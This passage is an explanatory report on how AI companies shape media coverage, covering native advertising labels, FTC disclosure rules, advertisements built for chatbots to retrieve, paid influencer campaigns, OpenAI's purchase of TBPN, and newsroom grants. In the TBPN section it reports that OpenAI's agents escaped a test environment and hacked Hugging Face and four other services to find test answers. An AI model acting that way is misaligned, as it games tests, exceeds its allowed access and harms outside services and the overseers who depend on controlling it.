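In *Going Native* (2016), the advertising researchers Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested whether labels help readers recognise sponsored articles as advertising. They showed 242 people a news website with a sponsored article on it. The page had 12 versions, which combined four label wordings with three positions (above, in the middle of or below the article). When questioned afterwards, fewer than 8 percent of participants recognised the article as advertising.

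People were about seven times as likely to recognise the advertisement when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used phrases such as "brand voice" or "presented by". But a sevenfold increase from a very low rate still leaves most readers unaware. If 2 percent of readers recognise an advertisement with a vague label, for example, only 14 percent would recognise it with a clear one.

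The second experiment helps explain why. Wojdynski and Evans tracked the eye movements of 60 people as they read. When the label was in the middle of the article, 90 percent of participants looked at it, compared with 60 percent when it was at the bottom and 40 percent when it was at the top, where publishers usually put it. Readers tend to go straight to the headline and text, and have learned to ignore the strip above them.

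Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski got a similar result from a larger and more varied group in *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*. They showed 738 American adults a sponsored article from Bank of America about people's attachment to their smartphones. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as an advertisement. Younger people, better educated people and those who read news mainly for information were more likely to recognise it. Participants reacted more favourably to sponsored content when the publisher was open about it.

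These rates depend on how the researchers asked. Someone who notices a label but forgets it before the questions come may be counted as not recognising the ad. Participants also have little reason to care who wrote the article, whereas a manager about to spend a million dollars on AI software might look harder. Both studies also predate ChatGPT. Still, the results would have to be very far off for most readers to be recognising sponsored articles.

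By the standard of these experiments, PMI's label is well worded but in the least effective position, and "Brought to you by Intel" is weak wording wherever it appears.

### The rules on advertisements that look like news

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general law against deceptive business practices. In December 2015 it published a policy statement on "deceptively formatted advertisements" and a guide for businesses. Both documents explain how the FTC applies the existing law.

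Under the FTC's policy, an advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable people about what it is or who is behind it, and this is likely to affect what they do. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a true statement in small print or a late explanation may not be enough. If people click on a headline because it looks like news, the ad has already deceived them, even if the next page reveals the sponsor.

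The guide gives practical advice:

- Put the label in front of the headline or above it, because people may not read any further.
- Use plain words such as "Ad", "Advertisement" or "Sponsored Advertising Content".
- Avoid "Presented by", "Brought to You by" and "Sponsored by" for an advertiser's own message. Readers may think that the company only paid for something other people wrote.
- Make sure that the label stays with the advertisement when other people republish it.

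The guide's advice on where to put the label conflicts somewhat with the eye-tracking experiment, in which people looked least at the top. The advice is meant for people who leave after the headline, while the experiment covered people who read the article. A publisher could reach both groups by printing the label twice.

Not everything a company pays for counts as an advertisement under these rules. If a maker of running shoes pays for a magazine article about beautiful holiday destinations, and the article doesn't promote the shoes, the FTC sees little risk of deception. This gives AI companies considerable freedom. If Tellmere pays for an article on "the future of work" that never mentions call centres, the article might not need to be labelled as an advertisement, even though it could persuade managers that they will soon need something like Tellmere's agent.

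The FTC applied the rules to the department store Lord & Taylor in 2016. The company had paid the online magazine Nylon to run an article about its new clothing line and had reviewed the text, but the article didn't disclose the payment. The same campaign included undisclosed payments to people with large Instagram followings. Lord & Taylor settled and agreed not to present paid advertising as independent. The guide also warns that everyone who helps create or present such an advertisement, which can include an agency as well as the advertiser, should make sure it doesn't mislead.

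### When the label gets lost

When somebody posts a sponsored article on social media, the platform usually builds a preview from the headline, a picture and the publisher's name. The label on the article's page may be left out, and the post may look exactly like one about a news story. In its guide, the FTC suggests putting the disclosure at the start of the web address, where a preview might show it. Amazeen and Chris Vargo examined sponsored articles from major American newspapers that people had shared on Twitter, and found that the disclosure was missing more than half of the time.

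Chatbots can remove a label more thoroughly, because they give readers an answer instead of the page. Suppose that Tellmere buys one of TIME's advertisements for AI agents and includes the question "Which AI agent is best for call centres?", with the answer that Tellmere's settles 90 percent of complaints. A month later, a manager puts the same question to a chatbot that has read the page. It replies that, according to TIME, Tellmere's agent settles 90 percent of complaints. The manager never sees the words "sponsored content" and can't tell from the reply that the claim came from an advertiser.

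Nobody has published a count of how often this happens, and Digiday found it unclear whether language models treat advertisements differently from journalism. But the advertisers are paying to influence what chatbots tell people. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday: "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." Mobian measures success by asking AI search engines the advertisement's questions and scoring the answers for visibility, favourability and accuracy. The scores Digiday lists don't include whether the answers mention that the information came from an advertisement, though this would be easy to add.

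TIME labels these advertisements, although Digiday reports that no policy yet requires it to. According to Marketing Brew, the page shown to agents identifies the sponsor and ends with information on where the content came from. The way the text is structured may still make the label easy to miss. On the page with the 2026 AI list, an advertisement for Ally, an online bank, appears before the first name. One of its questions is which bank is best for everyday spending and saving, and the answer recommends Ally's features. The label appears once, at the top. The questions and answers appear again in a block of code meant for search engines, where nothing marks them as advertising.

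API Evangelist (2026), a technology blog, studied the Ally advertisement and described it as a "structured knowledge object engineered for retrieval". The blog noted that a reader wouldn't ask a news magazine the questions in the advertisement. It also compared TIME's stated policy on AI agents with what the website did. Anthropic was not on the policy's list, but all of its agents received the plain-text pages and the advertisements.

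The FTC's 2015 guide came out years before people used chatbots to find news. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff wrote that people should know when an AI product steers them towards a company because of a commercial relationship. That advice covers a chatbot maker that takes an advertiser's money. But in TIME's case the advertiser pays the magazine, and the chatbot's maker may not know about the payment.

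AI companies could make their systems ignore sponsored text or repeat the label. Rob Derow of Boston Consulting Group told Digiday that the companies might also treat such pages as "cloaking", which means showing search engines something different from what human visitors see, and penalise the publisher.

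## Payments to online creators to promote AI

Companies pay online creators, people who have built an audience with their own videos and posts, to promote things to followers who may trust them much as they would a friend. Creators who do this are usually called influencers. In 2026, reporters described companies such as Microsoft paying creators to recommend chatbots, and a political group paying them to say that the United States must beat China in AI.

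### Selling chatbots

In February 2026, CNBC reported that Microsoft and Google had paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also hired creators. Shibu (2026), in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, attributed the figures to "sources", but CNBC's own wording, quoted by Plunkett in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, mentions only one unnamed person. Most creators probably earn far less. Megan Lieu, a business influencer whose biggest sponsor so far is Anthropic, said her largest contracts with any client are normally around $30,000.

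A company usually gets a series of posts or videos for this money. In shorter campaigns, AI brands pay up to $100,000 for a single post, according to Shibu. Some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to new tools. As in access journalism, a creator who mocks a company's product may not get early access to its next one.

Forgash (2025), in *Microsoft bets on influencers like Alix Earle to close the gap*, describes how Microsoft partnered with Earle to promote its chatbot, Copilot, which had far fewer users than ChatGPT. Earle, who was 24, had 12.6 million followers on Instagram and TikTok and had become famous by talking about her life while getting ready to go out. She worked out ideas with Microsoft but was free to improvise. In one video she asked Copilot how to look younger, and it recommended a good skincare routine. Her caption called Copilot "my mentor & therapist"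 and included the hashtag #copilotpartner. The video had 15.4 million views on TikTok.

Another creator, Brandon Edelman, filmed videos with the Copilot team in which he asked the chatbot about dating, travel and debt. Most appeared on Copilot's TikTok account, which had about a tenth as many followers as he did. So Microsoft was mainly hiring him as a presenter for its own channels.

The hashtag disclosed Earle's relationship with Microsoft, but neither the creators nor Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, would say how much the company paid. Mehdi said influencers were better value than traditional media but gave no figures. Anindya Ghose, a marketing professor, was "fairly certain it's working" because he doubted that Microsoft would otherwise continue. That is weak evidence, since companies sometimes keep paying for advertising that does little. The view counts show that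 the videos were popular, but many viewers may have kept using ChatGPT.

OpenAI has been expanding its own campaign. Instagram posts with a ChatGPT partner hashtag rose from 61 in June 2026 to 122 in July and 141 in August, according to 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026), a French summary of a Business Insider report. The count leaves out unlabelled posts and other platforms, and some of the increase could come from creators labelling their posts more consistently. The creators specialise in subjects such as fitness, travel, parenting and careers. One of them said her audience already used ChatGPT, so OpenAI's aim may be more to keep people from switching to a rival than to introduce them to AI.

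In early August OpenAI invited creators to a "summer camp" at a resort in New York's Hudson Valley, where rooms can cost more than $2,000 a night. Coleman (2026) mentions lessons on the company's latest tools, a session with a beekeeper and jars of OpenAI-branded honey in *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires*. OpenAI called the trip an educational event connected with its new product, ChatGPT Work. The company did not say whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel or rooms, or required them to post, according to *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

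Followers criticised the guests for promoting AI at a nature resort while data centres use so much energy and water, and questioned whether they were independent of OpenAI. At least one creator seems to have taken down a video afterwards. Another creator, Grace McCarrick, replied that the trip had not crossed any of her moral lines and that she was excited about AI.

Some creators refuse AI companies' money altogether. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, rejected $20,000 to promote image generators and told CNBC he would have refused a higher offer too. He did not want to support something that would make it "harder for normal people to make a living". Nobody has counted how many creators agree with him. The reaction to the summer camp suggests creators also have a commercial reason to refuse, because losing followers' trust makes them less valuable to future sponsors.

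### Paying creators to talk about China

The political campaign became public because SM4, the influencer marketing agency running it, tried to hire the journalist Taylor Lorenz to take part in the spring of 2026. Lorenz reported the offer in the technology magazine WIRED after several other creators confirmed that they had received similar ones.

SM4's client was Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from AI executives and investors, according to *The Influence Machine*.

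Accounts differ on whether OpenAI itself is a funder. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, names OpenAI as one. Philip Dowdell, in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, instead connects Build American AI to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman can give his own money without OpenAI contributing.

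Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to mention "why beating China is so important". Build American AI supplied sample lines. In one, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI, worries that China could get personal data "from me and my kids", and ends by saying, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

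The claim about China is debatable, but the words "I just learned" are a bigger problem because creators who say them would be presenting a paid message as their own discovery.

Two creators who make videos about family life posted similar messages. Megan Linke explained on Instagram how AI helps her stay organised and added it was important to "keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would help create jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. The Tech Oversight Project calls these ads "undisclosed", which is accurate only in that viewers could not find out who had paid for them.

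Build American AI wrote in a briefing document that it wanted to "extend beyond left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators to left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about their lives. According to the Tech Oversight Project, a Republican operative answered Lorenz's request for comment on the group's behalf, but the project doesn't report what the operative said. The group's choice of a Republican to speak for it is less revealing than the briefing document, which states whom the group wanted to reach.

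In November 2026 Dowdell described a larger operation on the political right. Dowdell writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. More than 80 influencers on X had shared links to a series of mostly pro-industry articles, and most gave no sign that anyone had paid them. Dowdell identified at least two dozen AI campaigns by following the links. The links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, before reaching the articles. An agreement in the firm's web code from 2023 promised creators a fee for each tracked "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up.

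This is good evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts and had a system for paying the people who made them. It doesn't prove that every influencer received money, and it gives little indication of who the clients were. Several campaigns favoured Nvidia, for example by praising the sale of its chips to China, but others also wanted those sales. Urban Legend declined to comment. One post did carry an advertising label and named Build American AI.

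### What the US rules require

Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, creators must clearly disclose a "material connection" to a company whose product they recommend. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) defines this as a connection that "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement" and that the audience wouldn't reasonably expect. A business or family relationship can count, as can a free product. A free stay at a $2,000-a-night resort could also count, even if OpenAI paid its guests no fee.

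Since 2023 the FTC has said that online disclosures must be "unavoidable" (*Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, Federal Register, 2023). In one example from the guides, an influencer recommends a vitamin in a post, but followers see the disclosure only if they click "more". This disclosure is inadequate because people can read the recommendation without clicking. The disclosure should also use at least the same means as the advertisement, according to JD Supra (2023), a site that publishes lawyers' commentary. If a creator praises a chatbot aloud in a video, a hashtag in the caption may not be enough.

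The posts described above varied a great deal in what they told viewers:

| Posts | Sign of payment | Sponsor named? |
|---|---|---|
| Earle's skincare video | #copilotpartner in the caption | Yes, through the product |
| ChatGPT posts counted on Instagram | Partner hashtag | Yes, through the product |
| Linke's and Madson's videos | Labelled as advertisements | No |
| Most X posts linked to Urban Legend | None | No |

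Viewers who know that Microsoft is paying Earle can discount her praise of Copilot. Viewers of Linke's video know it is an advertisement, but might guess that the advertiser makes an app for organising family life.

The rules may not cover Linke's video, because they refer to the "seller of the advertised product" and Build American AI isn't selling one. Linke does recommend AI in general, and some of the people behind the group profit when more people use AI, so a lawyer could argue that the video indirectly advertises a product. But the FTC's job is to protect consumers, and American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. Federal election law has its own disclosure rules, but they mostly concern political committees and messages about candidates. They may not cover a non-profit's video about competing with China that mentions no candidate, either.

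American law requires people working for foreign interests to disclose it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, prosecutors in 2024 charged two Russians with offences that included breaking this law, over a scheme that paid well-known right-wing influencers roughly $100,000 a week. No similar law covers an American group that pays American creators to talk about AI, so viewers' clearest protection is a creator choosing to name the sponsor.

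### Where creators and reporters meet

The FTC's endorsement rules treat a newspaper's reviewer differently from someone posting online. FTC staff have explained that readers generally understand that the newspaper pays the reviewer for an opinion and that the reviewer may not have bought the product, whereas people watching a video don't expect this. Reporters also usually have editors, and many outlets forbid them to take money from the people they cover, while a creator may decide alone whether to accept a fee and what to say in return.

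In practice the two often overlap. The Shade Room, which covers celebrity news for more than 28 million Instagram followers, published a sponsored word puzzle about ChatGPT. Earle gained status by appearing with Mehdi, the executive whose product she was paid to promote, on a panel about influencing at a major advertising festival in Cannes. The Copilot campaign then became earned media when Bloomberg reported on it. Forgash's story included an analyst's doubts but also repeated Copilot's fashion advice and a viewer's comment, "Just downloaded."

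Creators who interview executives can supply material for news stories without any company paying them. Fortune drew several headlines from Elon Musk's appearance on the podcast *Moonshots*, where the hosts, not Fortune's reporters, chose the questions. If the company owns the show, as OpenAI has owned TBPN since the spring, a reporter who quotes from it is quoting the company's own media.

Influencers can also send readers to articles that someone has paid for. Five articles in the Urban Legend campaigns came from the site Trending Politics, and Dowdell found that the site had filed four of them as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written like editorials, ran an unsigned article praising Nvidia's chip sales to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours of publication. A reader who sees the same argument from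 an influencer and on a news site could take them for two independent opinions, although one client may have paid for both.

Reporters who quote creators can make the same mistake. Suppose Tellmere pays a popular creator of small-business videos to say that its agent cleared her backlog of complaints. A journalist looking for a satisfied customer finds the video and quotes her. Researchers who code the article would probably count her as a customer, which would lower industry's measured share of the sources even though Tellmere paid her. The journalist could prevent this by asking her whether Tellmere had given her anything and printing the answer.

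## OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live online talk show about technology and business. Companies that want friendly airtime usually sponsor a show or send their executives on as guests rather than buy it. TBPN had often interviewed OpenAI's executives, and its advertisers included OpenAI's rival Google.

### Three hours a day with the industry

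John Coogan and Jordi Hays started the show in October 2024 as a podcast called *Technology Brothers*. Neither came from journalism. Coogan had co-founded Soylent, which sells meal-replacement drinks, and had worked at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Hays had founded an advertising company and a financial start-up. Black (2026) writes in *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?*, a Vanity Fair profile, that both had grown rich from selling companies and investing in new ones. "We're incredibly pro-tech," Hays says in RealClearBooks' *“TBPN” and the Rise of the Tech-Friendly Talk Show* (2026), an extract from a New Yorker profile.

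TBPN has broadcast for three hours every weekday since March 2025. In Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026), the show's president, Dylan Abruscato, says the hosts typically spend the first hour on the news, the second usually includes one or two famous executives, and the third goes to short interviews with founders announcing a product or an investment. The hosts bang a gong when a guest has raised money. When AI companies were poaching each other's researchers for enormous sums, TBPN covered the moves like transfers between sports teams and issued trading cards.

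Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Sam Altman have all been guests on TBPN. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, Greg Brockman and several other OpenAI leaders appeared one after another. Black notes that technology reporters had spent years begging for interviews like these.

About 70,000 people watch each episode, according to Abruscato. The audience is small, but Hays told Black that "you can just count the billionaires" in it. A company looking for investors may value such viewers more than a much larger general audience.

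TBPN expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and was profitable without outside investors, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. Axios gives TBPN's target for 2026 as $15 million, while Fortune (2026) gives about $30 million.

Most of this money came from the industry the show covered. On the day of the sale, TBPN credited 29 sponsors, including Google's chatbot Gemini and the New York Stock Exchange. The hosts also worked advertisements into their conversation, and Black lost count of how often they asked whether she had considered switching to one sponsor's accounting software. TBPN was therefore never independent of the technology industry, but it had many sponsors, some of which competed with each other. Hays called it the "Switzerland of technology".

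### The terms of the sale

OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase by publishing a staff memo from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. Simo promised that TBPN would keep running its programming, choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. She also wanted to use the hosts' "amazing comms and marketing instincts" outside the show. TBPN would wind down its advertising business and report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, describes Lehane as the company's head of PR.

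Neither side disclosed the price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a source told the Financial Times it was in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", while Television Academy gives a reported range of $100 million to $125 million. Even the lower range is 20 to 25 times TBPN's expected revenue for 2025. OpenAI planned to give up that revenue, which it could easily afford to do, having just raised $122 billion.

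OpenAI evidently bought TBPN to gain influence, at a time when its leaders had told staff to drop "side quests". Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) connects the deal to the public's growing dislike of AI. TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* notes that OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public.

The hosts had said they would never sell the show. In an article published a few months before the deal, Hays told Black that he couldn't imagine an acquisition that "doesn't make the content worse". He had earlier told The Information, a technology news site, that taking investors' money "would destroy us". Abruscato later explained that their ten-person company lacked the resources for the events and tours they had in mind.

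On the day of the sale, Coogan told viewers about his ties to Altman, whom he had known for about 13 years. Altman had invested in Coogan's first company and once rescued its fundraising with a five-minute phone call. Altman was also president of Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, when Coogan's second company took part. Coogan disclosed more than most outlets do about their owners, and what he disclosed shows that he had reasons to like Altman long before OpenAI paid him.

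### What editorial independence would require

Journalists are independent of an owner if the owner can't punish them for a story or reward them for dropping one. Freedom to choose guests is only part of that independence. If OpenAI cut TBPN's budget after an awkward interview, the show would have a reason to avoid another one, even if OpenAI never forbade it.

| Condition | What is publicly documented |
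|---|---|
| Hosts choose topics and guests | OpenAI promised this in its announcement |
| Hosts set the production schedule | OpenAI promised this too, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| Hosts control hiring and can't lose their jobs over coverage | Nothing |
| The show has a protected budget | Nothing, and it was due to lose its advertising income |
| Hosts do no publicity work for the owner | The opposite, since they advise OpenAI on marketing |
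| An outsider settles disputes | Nothing |

Lehane told Semafor that the promise of independence is "built into the agreement". But outsiders haven't seen the agreement, so they can't tell what the hosts could do if OpenAI broke the promise.

Coogan told viewers that the live format is a safeguard, because nobody at OpenAI can approve a sentence before he says it. This prevents censorship in advance, but an owner can still react afterwards. The hosts know this, just as reporters who depend on access know that their sources can react to coverage.

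The marketing work is the most serious problem. If the hosts advised OpenAI on how to explain a security failure and then interviewed one of its executives about it, they would be judging their own advice, and they might know things they had promised not to repeat. Large publishers avoid this conflict by keeping the staff who write for advertisers out of the newsroom, but at TBPN the same two people do both jobs.

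OpenAI has a reason not to interfere with the show. Lehane argues that the more independent TBPN is, and the more people recognise this, "the more effective it's going to be". The historian Margaret O'Mara similarly says in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that an audience may take a show less seriously if it looks like a PR vehicle. But a media executive at the marketing-software company HubSpot argues in Fortune (2026) that the audience "doesn't care who signs the checks".

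This incentive is strongest when criticism does OpenAI little harm. Altman posted that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company and that he would help by making "occasional stupid decisions". Jokes about those decisions would make the show look independent. Lehane's argument gives less reason to expect OpenAI to tolerate a story that could lower its share price just before it sold shares.

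Four months after the sale, the notes to TBPN's *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged* still thanked Cisco, CrowdStrike and other sponsors. If those companies were still paying, the show had some income of its own, which would make the hosts less dependent on OpenAI.

### Coverage of OpenAI before and after

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of how TBPN covered OpenAI before and after the sale. A few episodes give some idea.

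The show was already friendly to OpenAI before the sale. Eight months earlier, on the morning of the GPT-5 interviews, TBPN (2025) told newsletter readers in *We're Interviewing OpenAI Leadership All Day* that there was "no question the model is a huge milestone". In February 2026, the hosts named an episode *Anthropic’s Trust Nuke, OpenAI's new releases, Google Claims AI Crown*. The title sounds much harsher about Anthropic than about OpenAI, though it is weak evidence of what they said. The hosts had also begun to discuss job losses and chatbot users who develop psychosis, and Hays said they felt a responsibility to criticize big companies whose leaders came on the show.

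The best test of TBPN's coverage since the sale came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. TBPN made the hack its main story on July 22, according to the transcript in StationLM's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026). The hosts began with a satirical AI-generated song, "Regulate Me", and joked that the heads of AI companies had recorded it. They then explained clearly that OpenAI had turned off some safety restrictions to see how well its models could exploit software flaws, and that the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

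The hosts aired criticism of OpenAI. One read out advice from Nikesh Arora, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who thought OpenAI might have prevented the escape by first having its models check the test environment for weaknesses. The same host argued that the model had gone too far, and compared it to a fighter who is allowed to punch an opponent but not the referee. A colleague replied that OpenAI had told the model to find exploits, so it was less clear that the model had misbehaved. They agreed they needed to see the model's exact instructions.

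The discussion was better than one a press office would write, but it was mainly about whether the model had broken the rules and much less about whether the company had been careless. In the first 14 minutes, most of which were about the hack, nobody asked who at OpenAI had approved the test or mentioned that OpenAI owned the show. The transcript covers a shortened edition, so somebody may have mentioned the ownership elsewhere in that day's broadcast.

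General business reporters asked more about the company. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that, at a round table, Brockman had "dodged questions from journalists" about the hack. Two weeks later, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had breached four other services, and asked whether the public could trust the company to operate responsibly. These reporters had more time and more facts than TBPN's hosts had on July 22. TBPN returned to the story on August 6, the day before the second Fortune article.

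Columbia Journalism Review is more critical of TBPN. It quotes Hays as saying that fear also creates "an opportunity for commercial solutions", and finds that the hosts' analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. Still, after the sale, a July 21 episode covered allegations that both companies were trying to shape regulation for their own benefit, according to StationLM's index page *OpenAI and Anthropic Regulatory Capture Allegations*.

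Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI* argues that TBPN would not have to change after the sale because it was already indistinguishable from marketing, and asks, "What good is independence to a hype man?" If this is right, an unchanged tone after the sale wouldn't show that TBPN was independent, because OpenAI may have bought a show whose tone already suited it.

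A useful study would therefore need two comparisons, the first with TBPN's coverage of other AI companies. Suppose that 30 percent of the hosts' judgements of OpenAI were critical before the sale and 18 percent after it, while the figure for Google and Anthropic fell from 30 to 25 percent. A general change in the hosts' mood would account for five points of the 12-point fall, leaving seven as the best estimate of the sale's effect. The second comparison is with other outlets' coverage of the same events, which would show whether the hosts had been unusually kind to OpenAI all along.

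Axios doubted that OpenAI's competitors would keep giving interviews to a show OpenAI owned. TBPN co-host John Coogan hoped the leaders of other AI companies would come on the show. Their appearances can be counted from the guest list.

### Why executives like insiders' shows

TBPN belongs to a group of shows that people in the technology industry make largely for each other. The hosts of another, *All-In*, debated whether Jacob Coxon's resignation was a "psyop". Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the most technical of the group, has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers. In a monologue on the Hugging Face hack, Patel compared the agents' coordination to Philip II of Macedon building the army that his son Alexander would lead into Persia.

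Companies have long used media this way. General Electric sponsored a radio and television series presented by Ronald Reagan in the 1950s, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a short-lived website called Future in 2021. OpenAI went further than a sponsor by buying an existing show whose audience already trusted the hosts.

Executives get far more time on these shows than in a news report, which may use two sentences from an hour's interview. In October 2026, Altman talked over a beer for 53 minutes with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the Cheeky Pint episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. Collison asked why it had taken so long to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, and asked Altman to start by explaining the problem. Listeners who want to understand the problem may learn more from such an exchange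 than from a short news story.

Hosts from the industry also need less explained to them. Coogan says other shows would describe Amazon Web Services as Amazon's cloud computing business, while TBPN just calls it AWS. This saves time but shuts out people who don't work in technology, including many who are affected by the industry's products.

Most of all, executives on TBPN can expect a friendly conversation. In 2024 the publicist Lulu Cheng Meservey, who advised TBPN on its launch, published a manifesto, "Go Direct", warning founders not to let the media control their story. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, false rumours blamed one of the hosts' friends, whose company seeds clouds to make rain. The hosts had him on the show and he answered the rumours well, but they might have been just as welcoming if he hadn't.

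A relaxed executive can also reveal more than a guarded one. Hays told the New Yorker that guests had described their business on air as a big opportunity "because we're displacing labor". A reporter would have asked whose jobs they meant. TheWrap quotes Hays's response as "Say it better. Paint me a better vision for this technology." This was good publicity advice, and within two months Hays's job included advising OpenAI on publicity.

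### The quarrel with the press

These shows appeal to executives partly because many executives distrust reporters. *Tech vs. Journalism* (Wallace, 2021) describes a tech industry that felt bullied by "woke" journalists "who can't code", and reporters who felt bullied by touchy billionaires. Its example of this conflict is a New York Times investigation into the alleged mistreatment of Black employees at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The investor Peter Thiel had already secretly paid for lawsuits that destroyed Gawker Media.

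TBPN's hosts take a milder view. Hays told Black that journalists sometimes have good intentions but "miss the true story". This criticism has some merit, since a writer who followed AI closely would probably not have told TechRadar's readers that Altman had predicted superintelligence for 2025.

Reporters can find out and report how a company treats its staff without knowing how to code, as long as former employees will talk and an editor will publish what they say. Critics also point out that people with the most technical knowledge often have money in the industry or friends who do. Brown writes in *How the 'Technology Brothers' Seized Silicon Valley* that the industry's elite "gladly accepted a warm embrace" from TBPN while they were at odds with traditional media. Their choice of a warm interviewer doesn't show that traditional reporters were ill-informed.

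The hostility is also partly a performance. Before Black wrote her profile, TBPN spent 40 minutes criticizing an article of hers about Christianity in the technology industry, and Hays said she lacked the "literary chops" for the subject. He later phoned her to make peace and compared their feud to professional wrestling. Viewers from TBPN made the article one of her most popular of the year.

TBPN also depends on the newspapers its guests complain about. Coogan prepares by reading the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and The Economist. Abruscato says that when publicists offer the show exclusive news, the team sends them to those newspapers or Bloomberg, whose reporters will ask the "hard-hitting questions", and invites the executive on afterwards. If fewer newspapers could afford that reporting, TBPN would have less to discuss.

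### From the studio to the newspaper

This arrangement lets one announcement make news twice. Suppose Tellmere gives a newspaper the exclusive on a new version of its call-centre agent, and a reporter asks about the missing refund cases. The next day, Tellmere's chief executive appears on TBPN and predicts the end of the call centre. The show posts a 40-second clip on X and LinkedIn, and other outlets quote the prediction. Because their stories are about the prediction, they may leave out the missing refund cases.

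Coverage of the TBPN sale shows how news reports can attribute a company's words to someone else. CTV News' *OpenAI buys tech talk show TBPN in push to shape AI narrative* quoted Coogan's on-air assurance that the news was not an April Fool's joke. Axios quoted him as saying, "A core part of this is editorial independence," but he was reading that sentence aloud from Simo's memo. He then added in his own words that the hosts could say whatever they wanted. Axios therefore presented the new owner's promise to readers as the host's own statement that he was editorially independent.

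The error is small and easy to make when someone is reading aloud on a live show. Reporters can avoid it by checking the recording against the company's announcement. They can also name the owner whenever they quote the show, as in "told TBPN, which OpenAI owns".

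## AI company money in newsrooms

OpenAI owns TBPN and also helps fund journalism at outlets it doesn't own. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and reports that it has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years. That total leaves out several large one-off gifts. Microsoft and Google have given far less, and Anthropic has not begun giving.

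Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom. He discloses that two of the organisations that pass on OpenAI's money sometimes hire him as a consultant. He thinks newsrooms should use AI more than they do and doesn't tell them to refuse the money, but he wants them to remember that sums important to them hardly matter to OpenAI. The $25 million is about 0.02 percent of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised shortly before it bought TBPN.

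### Where the grants go

Much of the money passes through two non-profits, which choose the newsrooms. The American Journalism Project (AJP) funds non-profit local news organisations, and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism runs a programme that pays newspapers and other local outlets to hire AI engineers. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, also funds many kinds of charities, including newsrooms, through its People-First AI Fund.

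| Grant | Cash | Credits for AI services | What recipients are expected to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJP, 2023 | $5 million | $5 million | Experiment with AI and share the lessons |
| AJP, July 2026 | $5 million | $3 million | The same, and help build shared tools |
| Lenfest, 2024 | Part of $10 million from OpenAI and Microsoft | Part of the same $10 million | Share results and technical details with other newsrooms |
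| Lenfest, September 2026 | $5 million | $5 million | The same |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million for 163 non-profits | None announced | Show an interest in exploring AI |

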